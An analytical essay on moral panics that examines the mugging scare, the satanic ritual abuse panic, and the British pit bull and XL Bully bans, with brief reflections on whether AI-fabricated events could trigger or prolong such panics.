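Hall and colleagues defined a panic as a reaction "out of all proportion to the actual threat offered". The best-known objection came from Waddington (1995) in *Mugging as a Moral Panic*, first published in 1986. Waddington thought the claim about mugging was seriously flawed because street robbery was increasing at the time, and nobody who called the reaction excessive had said what a proportionate one would have been. Without such a standard, calling a public worry a "moral panic" may only mean that the sociologist doesn't share it.

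The statistics in *Policing the Crisis* are vulnerable to this. Hall and colleagues reported that robberies rose by 354 per cent from 1955 to 1965, or 35 per cent a year, and by about 98 per cent from 1965 to 1972, or 14 per cent a year. London muggings had risen by 129 per cent over four years, or 32 per cent a year. They concluded that the situation in 1972 was no worse than in the earlier period.

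But they had divided each total percentage rise by the number of years, which ignores compounding and so overstates yearly growth, especially over long periods. A rise of 354 per cent means that robberies multiplied by 4.54 in ten years, or about 16 per cent a year. The later rise was about 10 per cent a year. London muggings multiplied by 2.29 in four years, or about 23 per cent a year, so on this measure they grew faster than robberies had in the earlier decade.

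The absolute numbers also support Waddington. For every 100 robberies in 1955, there were 454 in 1965 and roughly 900 in 1972. On that scale, robberies rose by about 35 a year in the first period and 64 a year in the second. People who fear robbery have reason to care about the number of robberies as well as the percentage increase.

The London mugging figures, however, are weak evidence for either side. The police constructed them in 1973 and extended them back to 1968, when nobody used the category. Hall and colleagues tried many combinations of the published robbery figures and could not reproduce the mugging figures.

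Some replies to Waddington do not depend on these figures. Cohen accepts that it is fair to ask why sociologists call one reaction a panic and ignore another. But he points out that asking this assumes reactions can fail to match events, which is what the concept describes. Goode relies on the same point in his reply to critics over LSD.

Another reply is to examine the claims that people used to justify the reaction. Besides the claim that the crime was new, the main ones were that courts had gone soft and that severe sentences would deter offenders. Hall and colleagues had good evidence against both. The number of prisoners serving fixed terms of seven years or more had roughly doubled between 1960 and 1967. Sir Robert Mark, the head of London's police, believed that juries acquitted about half of the defendants who pleaded not guilty, but the proportion was about a third in the records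 of one firm of London solicitors. Home Office researchers looked for a fall in reported robberies after the Handsworth sentences and found none in any of the police areas they studied.

Comparing similar cases gives a partial answer to Waddington's question about a proportionate response. In the late 1960s two unemployed men tried to rob a Mr Shaw with a shotgun, which went off and killed him. The man who held the gun got life and his partner got twelve years. Four years after that trial, a boy in Handsworth got twenty years for a robbery in which nobody died. Two cases before different judges cannot prove much, but they suggest that the courts had departed from their own earlier standards. The sentences and the official claims were probably out of proportion. The public's worry may have been too, but that is less certain than *Policing the Crisis* makes it seem.

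### Satanic abuse, 1980s to 1990s

In August 1983 a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, told the police that a young man who worked at the McMartin preschool had molested her son. The police chief wrote to about 200 families, naming the suspect and asking them to question their children. Therapists at a Los Angeles clinic interviewed some 400 children and concluded that most of them had been abused. Children described secret tunnels and the killing of animals. A local television station broke the story in February 1984, and that spring a grand jury indicted seven people. Prosecutors dropped the charges against five of them in 1986. The case, one of the longest and most expensive criminal cases in American history, ended in 1990 without a conviction.

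By then, many people believed the abuse went far beyond one preschool. Children, and adults in therapy who said they were recovering lost memories, described secret cults that raped children, bred babies for sacrifice and ate human flesh. Cohen calls this one of the purest cases of moral panic, and notes that it brought together fundamentalist Christians and feminist psychotherapists, who agreed on little else.

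Kenneth Lanning, an FBI agent who specialised in the sexual victimisation of children, heard such stories in 1983 and 1984 and at first tended to believe them. In *Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse*, Lanning (1992) wrote that hundreds of victims were now accusing thousands of offenders of abusing or murdering tens of thousands of people, with "little or no corroborative evidence". He defined a satanic murder as one that two or more people plan rationally, mainly to fulfil a satanic ritual that calls for murder, and he could not find a documented example in the United States.

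Lanning thought most of the accusers were probably victims of some kind of abuse or trauma, and that their accounts mixed fact with misunderstanding, suggestion and things they had heard. He did not conclude that they were lying. He also described several ways the story spread.

Therapists were probably in the best position to influence what adults remembered, through hypnosis, leading questions and illustrated books of "satanic" activity made for treatment. One nationally known therapist told Lanning that police failed to learn about satanic abuse because they did not know how to ask leading questions.

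Police officers attended seminars on occult crime, which lasted one to three days and often had the same speakers. The topics ranged from heavy metal and Dungeons and Dragons to a theory that satanists were behind the Second World War and Watergate. Speakers presented newspaper cuttings and recordings of tabloid television as evidence, and officers who would normally have laughed at such material accepted it. The audience took away photocopied handouts, often with no author or source named. Some handouts listed 8 dates of satanic importance and others as many as 110.

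Television spread the story to the wider public. In October 1988, nearly 20 million American homes watched Geraldo Rivera's two-hour special on devil worship. Patients and therapists could watch such programmes, and police lecturers could show them. Believers could then take the resulting agreement between witnesses as proof. In one case, "experts" on satanic crime vouched for someone who said she was a deaf and mute fifteen-year-old who had escaped from a cult. Investigators found that she was a 27-year-old woman who could hear and speak. Her account matched the experts' beliefs because she had read the same books while in mental hospitals.

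Fear for children's safety predated the claims of satanic abuse. Many campaigners who had warned in the early 1980s that paedophiles were snatching 50,000 children a year later blamed satanists instead, using the same figure. The best national study estimated stereotypical kidnappings by strangers at 200 to 300 a year.

Two official inquiries in 1994 looked for evidence on a larger scale. In the United States, *Characteristics and Sources of Allegations of Ritualistic Child Abuse*, by Goodman, Qin and colleagues, surveyed psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers by post and received 6,910 valid replies. About 31 per cent had met at least one case of abuse connected with ritual or religion. Most of these had met only one or two, but 1.4 per cent of them, about 30 people, reported more than a hundred each. The study concluded that a very small group of clinicians made most of the reports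 of ritual abuse. The Los Angeles Times, in *Study Finds No Proof of Child Abuse by Satanists* (1994), put the number of accusations in the study at 12,000.

Goodman and colleagues asked clinicians what evidence there was, and most pointed to what a patient had said or done; one wrote "only patient's disclosure via hypnotherapy". The researchers found no hard evidence of cults that had abused children over generations, although they found a few cases of one or two abusers who used satanic themes. They also found convincing evidence of other abuse connected with religion. One fourteen-year-old boy had lost an eye in an exorcism, for which a court convicted the minister. This abuse was better documented, but there was never a comparable panic about it.

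The same team tested whether children might invent the stories unaided. The children they questioned knew stereotypes about the devil and crime but did not connect satanic activity with sexual abuse, so children were unlikely to be making up the stories on their own. Believers could cite this as support, but it would also be expected if adults had suggested the details, as Lanning thought parents and interviewers sometimes did without meaning to.

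In Britain, police investigated allegations of satanic abuse from 1988 to 1991. In Rochdale, social workers took about twenty children from their homes in 1990, after a six-year-old boy told his teachers he saw ghosts. Most of the children went home in early 1991, after a court found the investigation flawed and the allegations untrue, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Rochdale child abuse case & inquiry*. The government asked Jean La Fontaine, an anthropologist at the London School of Economics, to review the evidence nationally. Her study found no evidence of satanic abuse in any of the 84 cases it covered, The Independent reported.

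Three cases did involve some kind of ritual. According to extracts that The Independent obtained before publication, the abusers claimed magical powers, but their main purpose was sexual abuse, and what they did was unlike anything in the other 81 allegations. La Fontaine put much of the blame on evangelical Christians and self-proclaimed specialists. La Fontaine (1997) later wrote that, to an anthropologist, the allegations strongly recalled accusations of witchcraft in other societies. David Blunkett, then Labour's health spokesman, pointed out that many of the children in the study had nevertheless been sexually abused, and he was right to worry that sceptics might forget them.

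### Events and evidence

Only the panics over seaside youths and mugging began with verifiable incidents, a minor disturbance at Clacton and the killing of Arthur Hills. No court ever upheld the accusation at McMartin, and the national conspiracy that people inferred from such cases did not exist. Yet the satanic panic lasted longest. Because of it, authorities removed children from their parents and a few American states passed special laws against ritual crime.

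The lack of a verified event was not an obstacle to the satanic abuse panic. People believed the claims because a patient, a child or a police lecturer had told them, and because the accounts agreed. Since a panic could already start without a real outrage, being able to fabricate one with AI does not necessarily remove the main obstacle.

A fabricated event may even be easier to refute than an allegation that names no specific event. A video of a crime shows a place, and its maker usually claims a date, so the police can check whether it happened, but a secret cult has no known location for them to visit. Lanning warned detectives against trying to prove that alleged crimes did not occur, which he considered almost always impossible. He also describes a police "expert" on satanic crime who told a therapist that the scarcity of reported violence in a rural town was a sign of satanists, because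 any bodies found would have been the work of other killers.

Sceptics of the satanic panic, however, relied heavily on the lack of physical evidence. Goodman and colleagues note that, according to the FBI, federal authorities had never seized any pornography that showed ritual satanic abuse. Convincing fake photographs of ceremonies and altars might have sustained the belief for longer, or made La Fontaine's conclusion harder to reach. Fabricated evidence may therefore do more to prolong a panic than to start one.

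Stories seem to have spread faster when they began with a verified event. Clacton was national news within a day and the Hills killing within two, although the mugging story reached its height only after more than a month, following the judges' sentences. In the satanic case, eight years passed between *Michelle Remembers* (1980), a psychiatrist's book about a patient's recovered memories of a cult, and Rivera's broadcast. This suggests that anyone trying to start a panic without a verified event would find it hard to control the timing.

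The three panics seem to have needed only a moderate number of stories, carried by outlets that almost everyone saw or told by people whom others trusted. Most of the new material came from officials and professionals who, in the course of their work, made arrests, passed sentences, released crime figures and diagnosed patients. Much of it was true in the narrow sense that the arrest or the sentence had happened, so checking for forgeries would not have removed it. The thirty or so clinicians with more than a hundred cases each drew their influence from their qualifications and their patients, which an operator with a thousand invented accounts would lack.

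### The limits of these cases

Sociologists chose these episodes because a panic had occurred, so the episodes can show that a condition was present in a panic, but not how often it is present without one. Even if every panic in history began with a shocking story, a million other shocking stories could have led to nothing, and the chance that the next one causes a panic could be tiny. Estimating that chance would require counting the shocking stories that caused no panic as well as those that did.

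The disturbances at Southend in 1958 and Clacton in 1964 were similar but had different results. The same is true of the Shaw and Hills killings. These comparisons make it less likely that the incidents alone explain the panics. But they don't show what else was needed, because 1958 and 1964 differed in many ways besides how dull the weekend's news was. Cohen wanted researchers to ask why the same rate of the same problem alarms one country and not another.

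Paul Rock's objection to explaining panics by background anxiety applies to mugging, because people worried about crime, race, strikes and the young in 1972, but also in many years without a panic. The scholars who studied Mods and Rockers and mugging also thought from early on that the authorities had overreacted, so they collected examples of exaggeration more thoroughly than examples of restraint. Cohen's discussion of the distortions relies most on the most lurid headlines, though he noted that local newspapers were generally more detailed and accurate. This was perhaps because their readers knew the town had only one dance hall near the front, so "all the dance halls" could not have been smashed.

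## Dog-breed bans

A breed-specific law bans or restricts dogs by type, whatever a particular dog or its owner has done. British ministers announced a ban on pit bull terriers in 1991 and on the XL Bully in 2023, each within a week of a shocking attack. Both attacks were real, so neither case can show what an invented attack would have led to. But the attacks, speeches and votes all have exact dates, so the two cases are useful for measuring how quickly a vivid story can become law.

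### Pit bulls, 1991

People in Britain had worried about dangerous dogs since the 1970s. At first newspapers wrote mostly about guard dogs such as Rottweilers and German shepherds, and often linked the shepherds to fears of rabies. According to *The XL Bully Ban* (Walliss, Allen and Flynn, 2026), the press turned to fighting dogs as pit bulls became popular in the 1980s. Parliament strengthened the courts' powers over dangerous dogs in 1989, and in June 1990 the government published a consultation paper with further proposals.

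Dogs of several kinds attacked people in early 1991, according to a list an MP read out in Parliament (Hansard, 1991). An Alsatian killed its owner in Manchester in February, and in March a bull terrier mauled a baby in a pushchair in Sheffield. On 7 May two Rottweilers attacked a five-year-old boy in Bradford, who needed 80 stitches. The next day a collie nearly bit off a small girl's nose in Edinburgh, and two pit bulls tore off the nose and an ear of Frank Tempest, aged 54. On 18 May another pit bull mauled six-year-old Rukhsana Khan in a Bradford park, badly injuring her head and chest.

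Kenneth Baker, the home secretary, first said the issue was complex and needed careful thought. Newspapers attacked him for it, and in his memoirs he called his response "rather lame". The Conservatives expected a difficult election the following year, and Baker soon told the prime minister that they needed emergency legislation. The government stopped imports of pit bulls at midnight on 21 May. On 22 May, four days after the attack on Khan, Baker told MPs that he would ban people from owning or breeding them. On 10 June the Commons took his bill through every stage in one sitting, under a motion that limited debate. The Dangerous Dogs Act became law in late July, and most of it took effect on 12 August.

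Almost nobody with influence defended the dogs. Labour complained that Baker was doing too little and asked why he had left out Rottweilers. Baker said the RSPCA (the main animal welfare charity), the Kennel Club and the British Veterinary Association all wanted to get rid of fighting dogs. According to Hansard, Bob Cryer, a Bradford MP, told him in the debate that the government would have done nothing without the attack on Khan, "despite a long list of similar accidents".

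Baker explained his choice of dog in his memoirs, which Walliss and colleagues quote at length. He conceded that Alsatians and other family breeds caused most of the reported bites. But he expected trouble from the "green welly" brigade, meaning Conservative voters in the countryside, if he put their Alsatians, Dobermans and Rottweilers in the same category as pit bulls. It helped, he wrote, that the pit bull owners who appeared on television usually had tattoos and earrings, and dogs with names like Tyson and Killer. His account is unusually direct evidence for Cohen's idea that a folk devil has to be a soft target, which is often hard to check.

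There was still some sense in singling out pit bulls. Robert Maclennan, a Liberal Democrat MP, objected that a ban would leave about three quarters of the problem untouched, because pit bulls had carried out only 111 of London's 465 serious attacks in the past year. But by one estimate the country had about 10,000 pit bulls among several million dogs, so their share of the attacks was many times their share of the dog population. Neither figure is very reliable. According to Hansard, another MP pointed out early on 11 June that police forces did not routinely record a dog's breed.

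Some of the rhetoric and parts of the law look more like panic. Baker cited an animal psychologist's view that every pit bull turns bad some time after its first birthday. The Act also banned the Japanese tosa, although the country had only one known tosa, and later that year Baker added two South American breeds that nobody was known to keep in Britain. The owner of a suspected pit bull had to prove that it wasn't one, which reversed the usual burden of proof.

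After a short burst of activity, enforcement was patchy, according to earlier research cited in *Responses to the issue of status dogs* (Harding, 2022). In 1997 Parliament let courts spare a banned dog that posed no danger, if its owner was a fit person to keep it. By 2008 a High Court judge had called the Act "a notoriously ill-conceived statute" (*Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991*, 2025). The pit bull ban still remained in force, and ministers kept the power to add other fighting types to the list by order.

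### The XL Bully, 2021 to 2023

The XL Bully is the largest variety of the American Bully, a crossbreed that breeders developed from pit bulls and bulldogs. It can weigh more than 60 kilograms, and the first ones probably reached Britain in 2014 or 2015. It was legal because it did not match the official description of a pit bull. The main events leading to the ban were these:

- November 2021: an XL Bully killed ten-year-old Jack Lis at a house in Caerphilly, Wales. His mother, Emma Whitfield, became a campaigner.
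- December 2021 to May 2023: three men died after attacks by dogs that journalists described as XL Bullies, at a kennels in Scotland, in Wrexham and in Greater Manchester.
- About 30 June 2023: Lawrence Newport, a law lecturer, began a campaign for a ban. He had published a blog post about the rise in deaths a month before, and the head of a victims' group had asked him to run it.
- August 2023: Bully Watch, a pressure group that catalogued attacks by large Bully-type dogs, published a report that blamed them for a large share of the year's attacks.
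- 9 September: an XL Bully crossbreed attacked Ana Paun, aged eleven, in Bordesley Green, Birmingham, and bit two men who tried to help her. A video of the attack went viral.
- 10 September: the home secretary, Suella Braverman, called the dogs a "clear and lethal danger" and said that she had asked for urgent advice on a ban.
- 14 September: Ian Price, aged 52, died after two dogs attacked him in Stonnall, Staffordshire, reportedly while he was defending his mother.
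- 15 September: the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a ban by the end of the year. Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, supported it.
- 31 October: ministers laid the order before Parliament, and it came into force that day.

From 31 December owners had to muzzle their XL Bullies in public and could no longer sell them or give them away. From 1 February 2024 it was a crime in England and Wales to own one without a certificate of exemption, which required owners to insure the dog and have it neutered.

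Ministers therefore took six days to promise a ban after the filmed attack in 2023, and four days in 1991, before smartphones, when the news came from papers and television. Social media may have made the attack easier for the public to see, but they did not make the government act faster. Once Baker had given in, the only real delay was getting the law through Parliament. In 2023 ministers could use the power he had created, but experts first had to agree on what an XL Bully was.

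### Why the Birmingham video mattered

Severity does not explain why ministers acted in 2023 and not in 2021, since the 2021 attack killed a child, Jack Lis, and the 2023 attack in Birmingham killed nobody. One difference is that millions of people could watch the Birmingham attack on Ana Paun, and another is that by then a campaign was ready to use it. Newport writes in Skeptic's *American Bully XL Attacks and the Campaign That Banned the Breed* that somebody in politics had told him he would need to "make it a national issue" before ministers would listen. He says 77 days passed between the start of the campaign and Sunak's announcement.

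Journalists quickly established that the video was real, and they found evidence that a synthetic video would have lacked. The girl's mother told BBC News that her daughter had spent a night in hospital (*Suella Braverman orders urgent advice on banning American bully XLs*). Euronews (2023) reported that police had spoken to the owner and moved the dog to secure kennels.

The attack had also happened the day before Braverman spoke, in an ordinary district of England's second-largest city, so parents could imagine it on their own street. A clip of an attack in Texas, or one from several years ago, might have horrified them just as much without seeming like a reason to change British law.

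Braverman's intervention was probably as important as the video itself. As home secretary, she did not control the list of banned dogs, which belonged to Defra, the environment department. *Home Secretary pushes for ban on American bully XL dogs* (ITV News, 2023) reported that officials there doubted a ban was feasible because the XL Bully was not a recognised breed. Once she had publicly demanded a ban, journalists could ask any minister not just whether a dog was dangerous but whether the government would act. Sunak announced a ban five days later. He mentioned both Price's death the day before and the horror people felt at "the videos we have all seen" (The Press and Journal, 2023).

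The effect of the Birmingham video cannot be separated from the effect of that death, part of which somebody also filmed. Two days after the announcement, the environment secretary, Thérèse Coffey, wrote in *Environment Secretary on the XL Bully ban* (2023) that a ban had been "under consideration for some time". A minister would say this whether or not it was true, but the Welsh rural affairs minister had been writing to the UK government about the dogs for years. The events of that week probably decided when the ban came, but it is less clear whether it would have come without them.

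### Panic or justified alarm

Newport's main argument for the ban was the dogs' share of deaths. By his count, XL Bullies were responsible for two of Britain's four fatal dog attacks in 2021, and American Bullies for five of ten in 2022 and five of nine in 2023. He doesn't always distinguish XL Bullies from smaller American Bullies.

Official figures can confirm that deaths rose, but not which dogs were responsible. *Why is the XL Bully being banned?* (2023), The Ferret's fact-check of the campaigners' claims, reports 30 deaths from dog attacks in England and Wales from 2013 to 2021. That is 3.3 a year, the same as Newport's average for Britain since 2001. Newport has ten deaths in 2022 and nine in 2023, whereas the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents has six and twenty, according to GB News (2026). Part of the difference may come from deaths being registered in a later year than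 they occurred. Both two-year totals, 19 and 26, are far above the six or seven that the old average would predict.

The share of deaths means little without knowing how many XL Bullies there were. Defra first estimated 10,000, but owners later registered more than 57,000. The higher figure cuts the apparent risk from each dog to less than a fifth, and critics have used it to argue that ministers exaggerated the danger. But 57,000 was still only about half of one per cent of the country's roughly 11 million dogs in 2023. If these dogs caused 12 of the 23 deaths on Newport's list, their share of the deaths was about a hundred times their share of the dog population.

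This ratio holds up fairly well even with less favourable assumptions. The American Bully Kennel Club, which registers the breed and has an obvious interest in it, objects in *Bully Watch Research based on fraud bias and hype* (2023) that police had confirmed only four of the deaths since 2021 as caused by XL Bullies, against the eleven that Bully Watch claimed. Four deaths out of 23 would still be more than thirty times the breed's share of the dog population. If owners hid as many dogs as they registered, it would be about seventeen times. On the other hand, five deaths in a year among 57,000 dogs means that only about one XL Bully in 11,000 killed somebody, and nearly all owners were right that theirs wouldn't.

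Critics have a better case against the other statistics. Bully Watch attributed 341 of 841 attacks in 2023 to American Bullies, but it collected its data from news reports and posts on Facebook and Nextdoor. Once people are talking about one kind of dog, they are more likely to post about it and to call any large, muscular dog by its name. The government's advisers on animal welfare found that nobody kept reliable figures for bites by breed. The Animal Sentience Committee's *XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act* (August 2025) describes an "evidence void at the heart of this legislation".

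Some of the danger may have come from the owners. The vet David Martin told MPs in October 2023 that organised dog-fighters still used pit bulls, while criminals kept XL Bullies for intimidation and cropped their ears to make them look tougher (Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, *Pet Welfare and Abuse*, 2023). Samantha Gaines of the RSPCA added that a fashionable and expensive breed attracts careless breeders, whose puppies are more likely to become aggressive. If Martin is right, these criminals might buy some other large dog after a ban. This may already have happened once, since some people believe breeders produced the XL Bully to get round the ban on pit bulls.

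Unlike Baker, ministers in 2023 left no memoir about whom they wanted to target. Coffey wrote that some people seemed to value the dogs as status symbols for their "aggressive temperament", a remark aimed at owners as much as dogs. Sophie Coulthard, an owner who challenged the ban in court, called the ban a quick win for a government that needed votes. She may be right about the motive, but a policy adopted to win votes can also be justified.

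Waddington's objection to calling the mugging scare disproportionate applies here too, since nobody has said how many deaths would justify a ban. Public concern about XL Bullies was probably proportionate, because a type of dog that had hardly existed in Britain ten years before was involved in perhaps half of all fatal attacks. Hostility toward owners in general was harder to justify, as was ministers' confidence that a ban would solve the problem. The reaction in 1991 comes closer to a moral panic, because Baker himself believed that other dogs did most of the biting and left them out of the ban partly because of who owned them.

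The courts ruled only on whether the 2023 decision was lawful. In December 2024 the High Court found the government's first assessments of the ban's effects on disabled people and other protected groups inadequate, but let the ban stand. The judge accepted that Coffey had acted rationally on the available evidence about attacks, according to *Judicial Review Challenge to XL Bully Ban Dismissed* (2024), a summary by Francis Taylor Building, the chambers of two of the government's barristers. The Court of Appeal later upheld the ban, according to The Independent's *XL bully ban upheld after campaigners lose Court of Appeal challenge*.

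### What happened to the number of attacks

Police record an offence when an out-of-control dog injures a person or an assistance dog. These offences rose 83 per cent, from 16,040 in 2020 to 29,400 in 2025, according to figures that the *Daily Mirror* obtained and Elliott reported for the radio station LBC. The BBC got higher totals from 42 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales. Its article *Our son's jaw was left in pieces after dog attack*, by Fagg, Bish and Rinne, gives 30,276 offences in 2023, 31,276 in 2024 and 32,746 in 2025.

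In the BBC's series, offences rose by 21 per cent in 2023, before it was a crime to own an unregistered XL Bully, and then by 3 per cent and 5 per cent in the next two years. The continued rise could mean that the ban failed, or the smaller increases could mean that it slowed the rise. Neither conclusion is safe, for several reasons.

The offence may now cover more incidents, because new guidance to prosecutors brought attacks by dogs on other dogs under it. The campaign group that supports the ban gave this as a possible reason for the 9 per cent rise in the first five months, according to The Independent's *Number of dog attacks rose after XL Bully ban*. Publicity may also have encouraged more people to report bites. Police in Cleveland, in north-east England, recorded 138 offences in 2019 and 508 in 2025, and dogs there are unlikely to have become nearly four times as dangerous in six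 years.

XL Bullies did not disappear after the ban. Tens of thousands of owners legally kept their dogs, which must be muzzled in public but not at home, where several of the deaths since the ban took place. Esther Martin, for example, died two days after the ban took full effect, when two XL Bullies attacked her at her son-in-law's house in Essex. Police expect the number of XL Bullies to fall only as the dogs die of old age.

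The total number of offences is also a poor measure of what the ban was meant to prevent. James McNally, a solicitor with about 400 current dog-attack claims, told MPs that most involved a single bite and that maulings were relatively rare. If XL Bullies had caused 5 per cent of the injuries in 2023 (an invented figure), preventing all of them would have removed about 1,500 offences, roughly the same as the rise in the total between 2024 and 2025. Deaths would be a better measure, but there are so few that the number could double by chance from one year to the next.

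Finally, the ban had no comparison group. It applied to England and Wales on the same day, and Scotland introduced its own three weeks later. Northern Ireland waited until the end of 2024, but it is small and serious attacks there are too rare to compare. Police log breeds inconsistently, so researchers also can't compare injuries caused by XL Bullies with those caused by other large dogs before and after the ban.

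By January 2025 police had seized more than 4,500 suspected XL Bullies. Police expected to spend as much as £25 million on kennels and vets, compared with £4 million in 2018. Many of the dogs spent months in kennels while waiting for a court to decide whether they were XL Bullies, and Martin said this could itself make a dog dangerous.

### Bans in other countries

Other countries have banned breeds too, and people on both sides cite those bans. Newport told MPs that Britain had half as many deaths from dogs per person as the United States, where pit bulls caused 60 to 70 per cent of them, and he credited the 1991 ban. His comparison doesn't account for the number of dogs in each country. He also said that pit bulls still caused about 30 per cent of British deaths before 2019, a high share given that breeding them had been illegal for more than 25 years.

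On the other side, the animal behaviourist Jo-Rosie Haffenden told Countryfile, in *Two years on*, that a study in the *Journal of the American Veterinary Medical Association* had found that such laws reduce neither the number of bites nor their severity. She added that Italy, the Netherlands and parts of Canada had repealed bans on pit bulls and seen no increase afterwards. This is an opponent's summary of the research, reported in a magazine. Comparisons before and after a repeal also share the weakness of the British figures, unless researchers follow similar places that kept their bans over the same years. A ban on a rare but powerful dog could also save a few lives without changing the number of bites.

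*Panic Policy Making* (Brisbin and Hunter, 2015) examines why state, provincial and local governments in Canada and the United States have passed laws against Rottweilers, pit bulls and other dogs after dog bites. It proposes a model of "panic policymaking" that combines research on moral panics with work on how people respond to risk and on why policies suddenly change after long periods of stability.

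The British government has since changed its rules without lifting the ban. Since 1 July 2026, owners of exempted dogs have no longer needed insurance against injuries to other people. Since 1 November, it has been illegal to leave a child of about twelve or younger alone with a banned type of dog, according to the veterinary charity PDSA's *Banned dog breeds*. The second change addresses attacks at home, which muzzles in public cannot prevent, but it covers only banned types. The Manchester man who died in 1991 had an Alsatian, which is not a banned type.

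### What was in place before the video

Most of the conditions in theories of moral panic were already met before Rukhsana Khan and Ana Paun became national news. The table shows how the eight conditions apply at each date.

| Condition | Before 18 May 1991 | Before 9 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior anxiety | Yes: years of press coverage, a 1989 law and a 1990 consultation | Yes: deaths since 2021 and the Welsh minister's letters |
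| Suitable folk devil | Yes: fighting dogs with no strong defenders | Partly: national charities opposed a ban |
| Triggering event | Partly: the attack on Frank Tempest | Yes: the killing of Jack Lis, but no ban followed |
| Supply of vivid stories | Yes: serious attacks almost every month | Yes: more deaths and Bully Watch's catalogue |
| Claims-makers with standing | Yes: MPs and the Labour Party | Yes: Newport, Emma Whitfield and the Welsh minister |
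| Official response | Partly: earlier laws, no ban | Little: a working group had finished in July but published nothing |
| Apparent consensus | Mostly, on the need for stricter control | No |
| Room on the public agenda | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The Birmingham video, which showed a dog attacking a child, supplied a new triggering event, and officials responded within a day. Politicians appeared to agree within the week, but a coalition that included the RSPCA, Dogs Trust, the Kennel Club and the British Veterinary Association opposed the ban and told reporters so. McRobbie and Thornton had argued that folk devils with organised defenders could now answer back. Here the defenders included some of the best-known charities in Britain, and they still lost in six days. Their argument about the causes of aggression in dogs had to compete with the video of the attack.

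In both cases, as in the mugging scare, the media covered a domestic story alongside major foreign news. The day before Baker's statement in May 1991, a suicide bomber killed the former Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi. In September 2023, an earthquake in Morocco and floods in Libya killed thousands of people in the same week as the Birmingham attack.

If the Birmingham video had been synthetic, the police could have said so by the next day, and Braverman might have looked foolish. But Price would still have died that Thursday, and there would still have been the campaigners, the earlier deaths and the power to ban a type of dog by order. The same fake in 2018, before anyone had begun to count deaths from XL Bullies, would probably have led only to a police denial.

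AI-made stories might have been more useful to a campaign as false entries in a list of attacks. Bully Watch's catalogue relied partly on social media posts, and a few dozen invented attacks would have been hard to notice among 841. Ministers would not necessarily have looked for them. According to the veterinary news site MRCVSonline, the High Court judge held that Coffey did not have to verify each reported attack before acting. That is reasonable, since no minister could personally investigate hundreds of dog bites, but it means that an official response can rest partly on stories that nobody in government has checked.

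## Panics that failed to start, and what moves public concern

The evidence from dog-breed bans, like the older case histories, leaves out frightening events that caused no panic. Researchers can fill this gap by studying problems that seemed likely to cause a panic but didn't, or by using polls that repeat the same question for years, since these cover calm periods as well as alarmed ones.

### A threat the police could not describe

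The historian Philip Jenkins set out to debunk alarm about child pornography on the internet but changed his mind. In *Failure to Launch* (Jenkins, 2009), he later asked why so few people shared his concern. He argued that the subject had everything needed for a moral panic. Parents already feared paedophiles, nobody of any standing would defend them, and the victims were children. Yet he judged the public response to be almost non-existent.

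Jenkins's main explanation is that the police did not understand the technology and had little idea how the trade worked, while the traders were skilled at concealment and deception. Officers interpreted the evidence in terms of crimes they already knew, so they neither recognised nor publicised a new form of criminal organisation. Jenkins adds that it is much easier to start a panic about small criminals than about large or well-connected ones, which fits Cohen's idea of the soft target.

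If Jenkins is right, claims-makers need both standing and enough understanding of a threat to sum it up for a reporter. A chatbot can now explain a technical subject in plain words to a police officer or a campaigner, which might remove part of this obstacle, but only after somebody has uncovered the facts.

However, ignorance does not always prevent a panic. During the satanic abuse panic, lecturers at police seminars told a simple story about cults that did not exist. Perhaps a lack of understanding prevents a panic only when nobody offers a simple story in its place.

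It is also debatable whether this panic failed to start. *Fads in Fear* (Best, 2021), a sociologist's essay on why crime waves come and go, lists "cyber porn" among the American crime scares of the past forty years, so people did become alarmed about something close to Jenkins's subject. *Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2008) tests the claim that modern people calculate their personal risks instead of panicking about the social order. Looking at fears about paedophilia and the internet, Cavanagh found that this claim treats both risk and panic as more uniform than they are. Anyone who counts panics that did and did not happen has to make a similar distinction between panic and other responses.

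If the trade was as dangerous as Jenkins had come to believe, a strong public reaction might have been justified alarm rather than a moral panic. So his case is better evidence of how a real problem can escape attention than of how an exaggerated one does.

### Room for only a few worries

Many problems escape attention because others are competing for it. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in public arenas such as the news media, each of which has a finite "carrying capacity". The arenas are linked, so a problem that does well in one may gain attention in another, but it needs a steady supply of drama to keep that attention. In their hierarchy, which the blog post *Celebrity status* quotes from a later article, a few problems become celebrities, professionals and activists keep a larger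 number alive, and most remain on the margins.

Some arenas are small enough that their capacity can be measured. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, put the capacity of an American network newscast at 12 to 15 stories in about 22 minutes. The front page of the *New York Times* usually had eight stories and one photograph, or seven stories and two photographs. The audience's capacity was smaller. People named at most four or five important issues on average, even when pollsters let them name as many as they liked.

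Zhu wrote just after an earlier fall in the cost of publishing. Desktop computers, computerized mailing lists and inexpensive video cameras had let thousands of interest groups run their own campaigns, and cable television had added 24-hour news. He thought these changes increased the volume of material, but he found little evidence that they increased the number of issues in the news, and he was fairly sure they did not increase the number an audience could care about. AI again makes material cheaper to produce, but it doesn't give readers more time or much more patience.

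Zhu tested whether issues displace one another by following the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession from June 1990 to April 1991. He compared news coverage of each issue with the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem. An early version of his analysis suggested that studies of one issue at a time had overestimated the effect of news coverage by 30 to 78 per cent because they ignored competing issues. The final results were mixed. Some issues competed with each other, while in other cases one issue drew attention from another but not the reverse. These results rest on only 16 polls, which Zhu turned into a 48-week series by drawing straight lines between them.

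Competition between issues cannot fully explain public concern. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, asked how any issue could stay in the news for years if competition were so intense. *Situation or Social Problem*, a study of 475 newspaper articles about homelessness, found that some did not present it as a social problem. Its author took this as a challenge to the idea that social problems necessarily compete in a zero-sum game. A local newspaper can, for example, report a homeless person's death on the street without presenting homelessness as a wider problem.

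Best's examples help to explain why room on the public agenda was an unreliable condition for a panic in earlier cases. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American television showed nothing else for days and ordinary crime almost vanished from the news. A new scare could hardly have started that week. But few events fill a whole newscast. The Munich killings in 1972 and the Libyan floods in 2023 led the news but left room for stories about muggers and dogs. An exceptional event may therefore block a panic, while a week with little news may make one easier to start. Best notes that many American crime waves seem to begin in the slow summer months.

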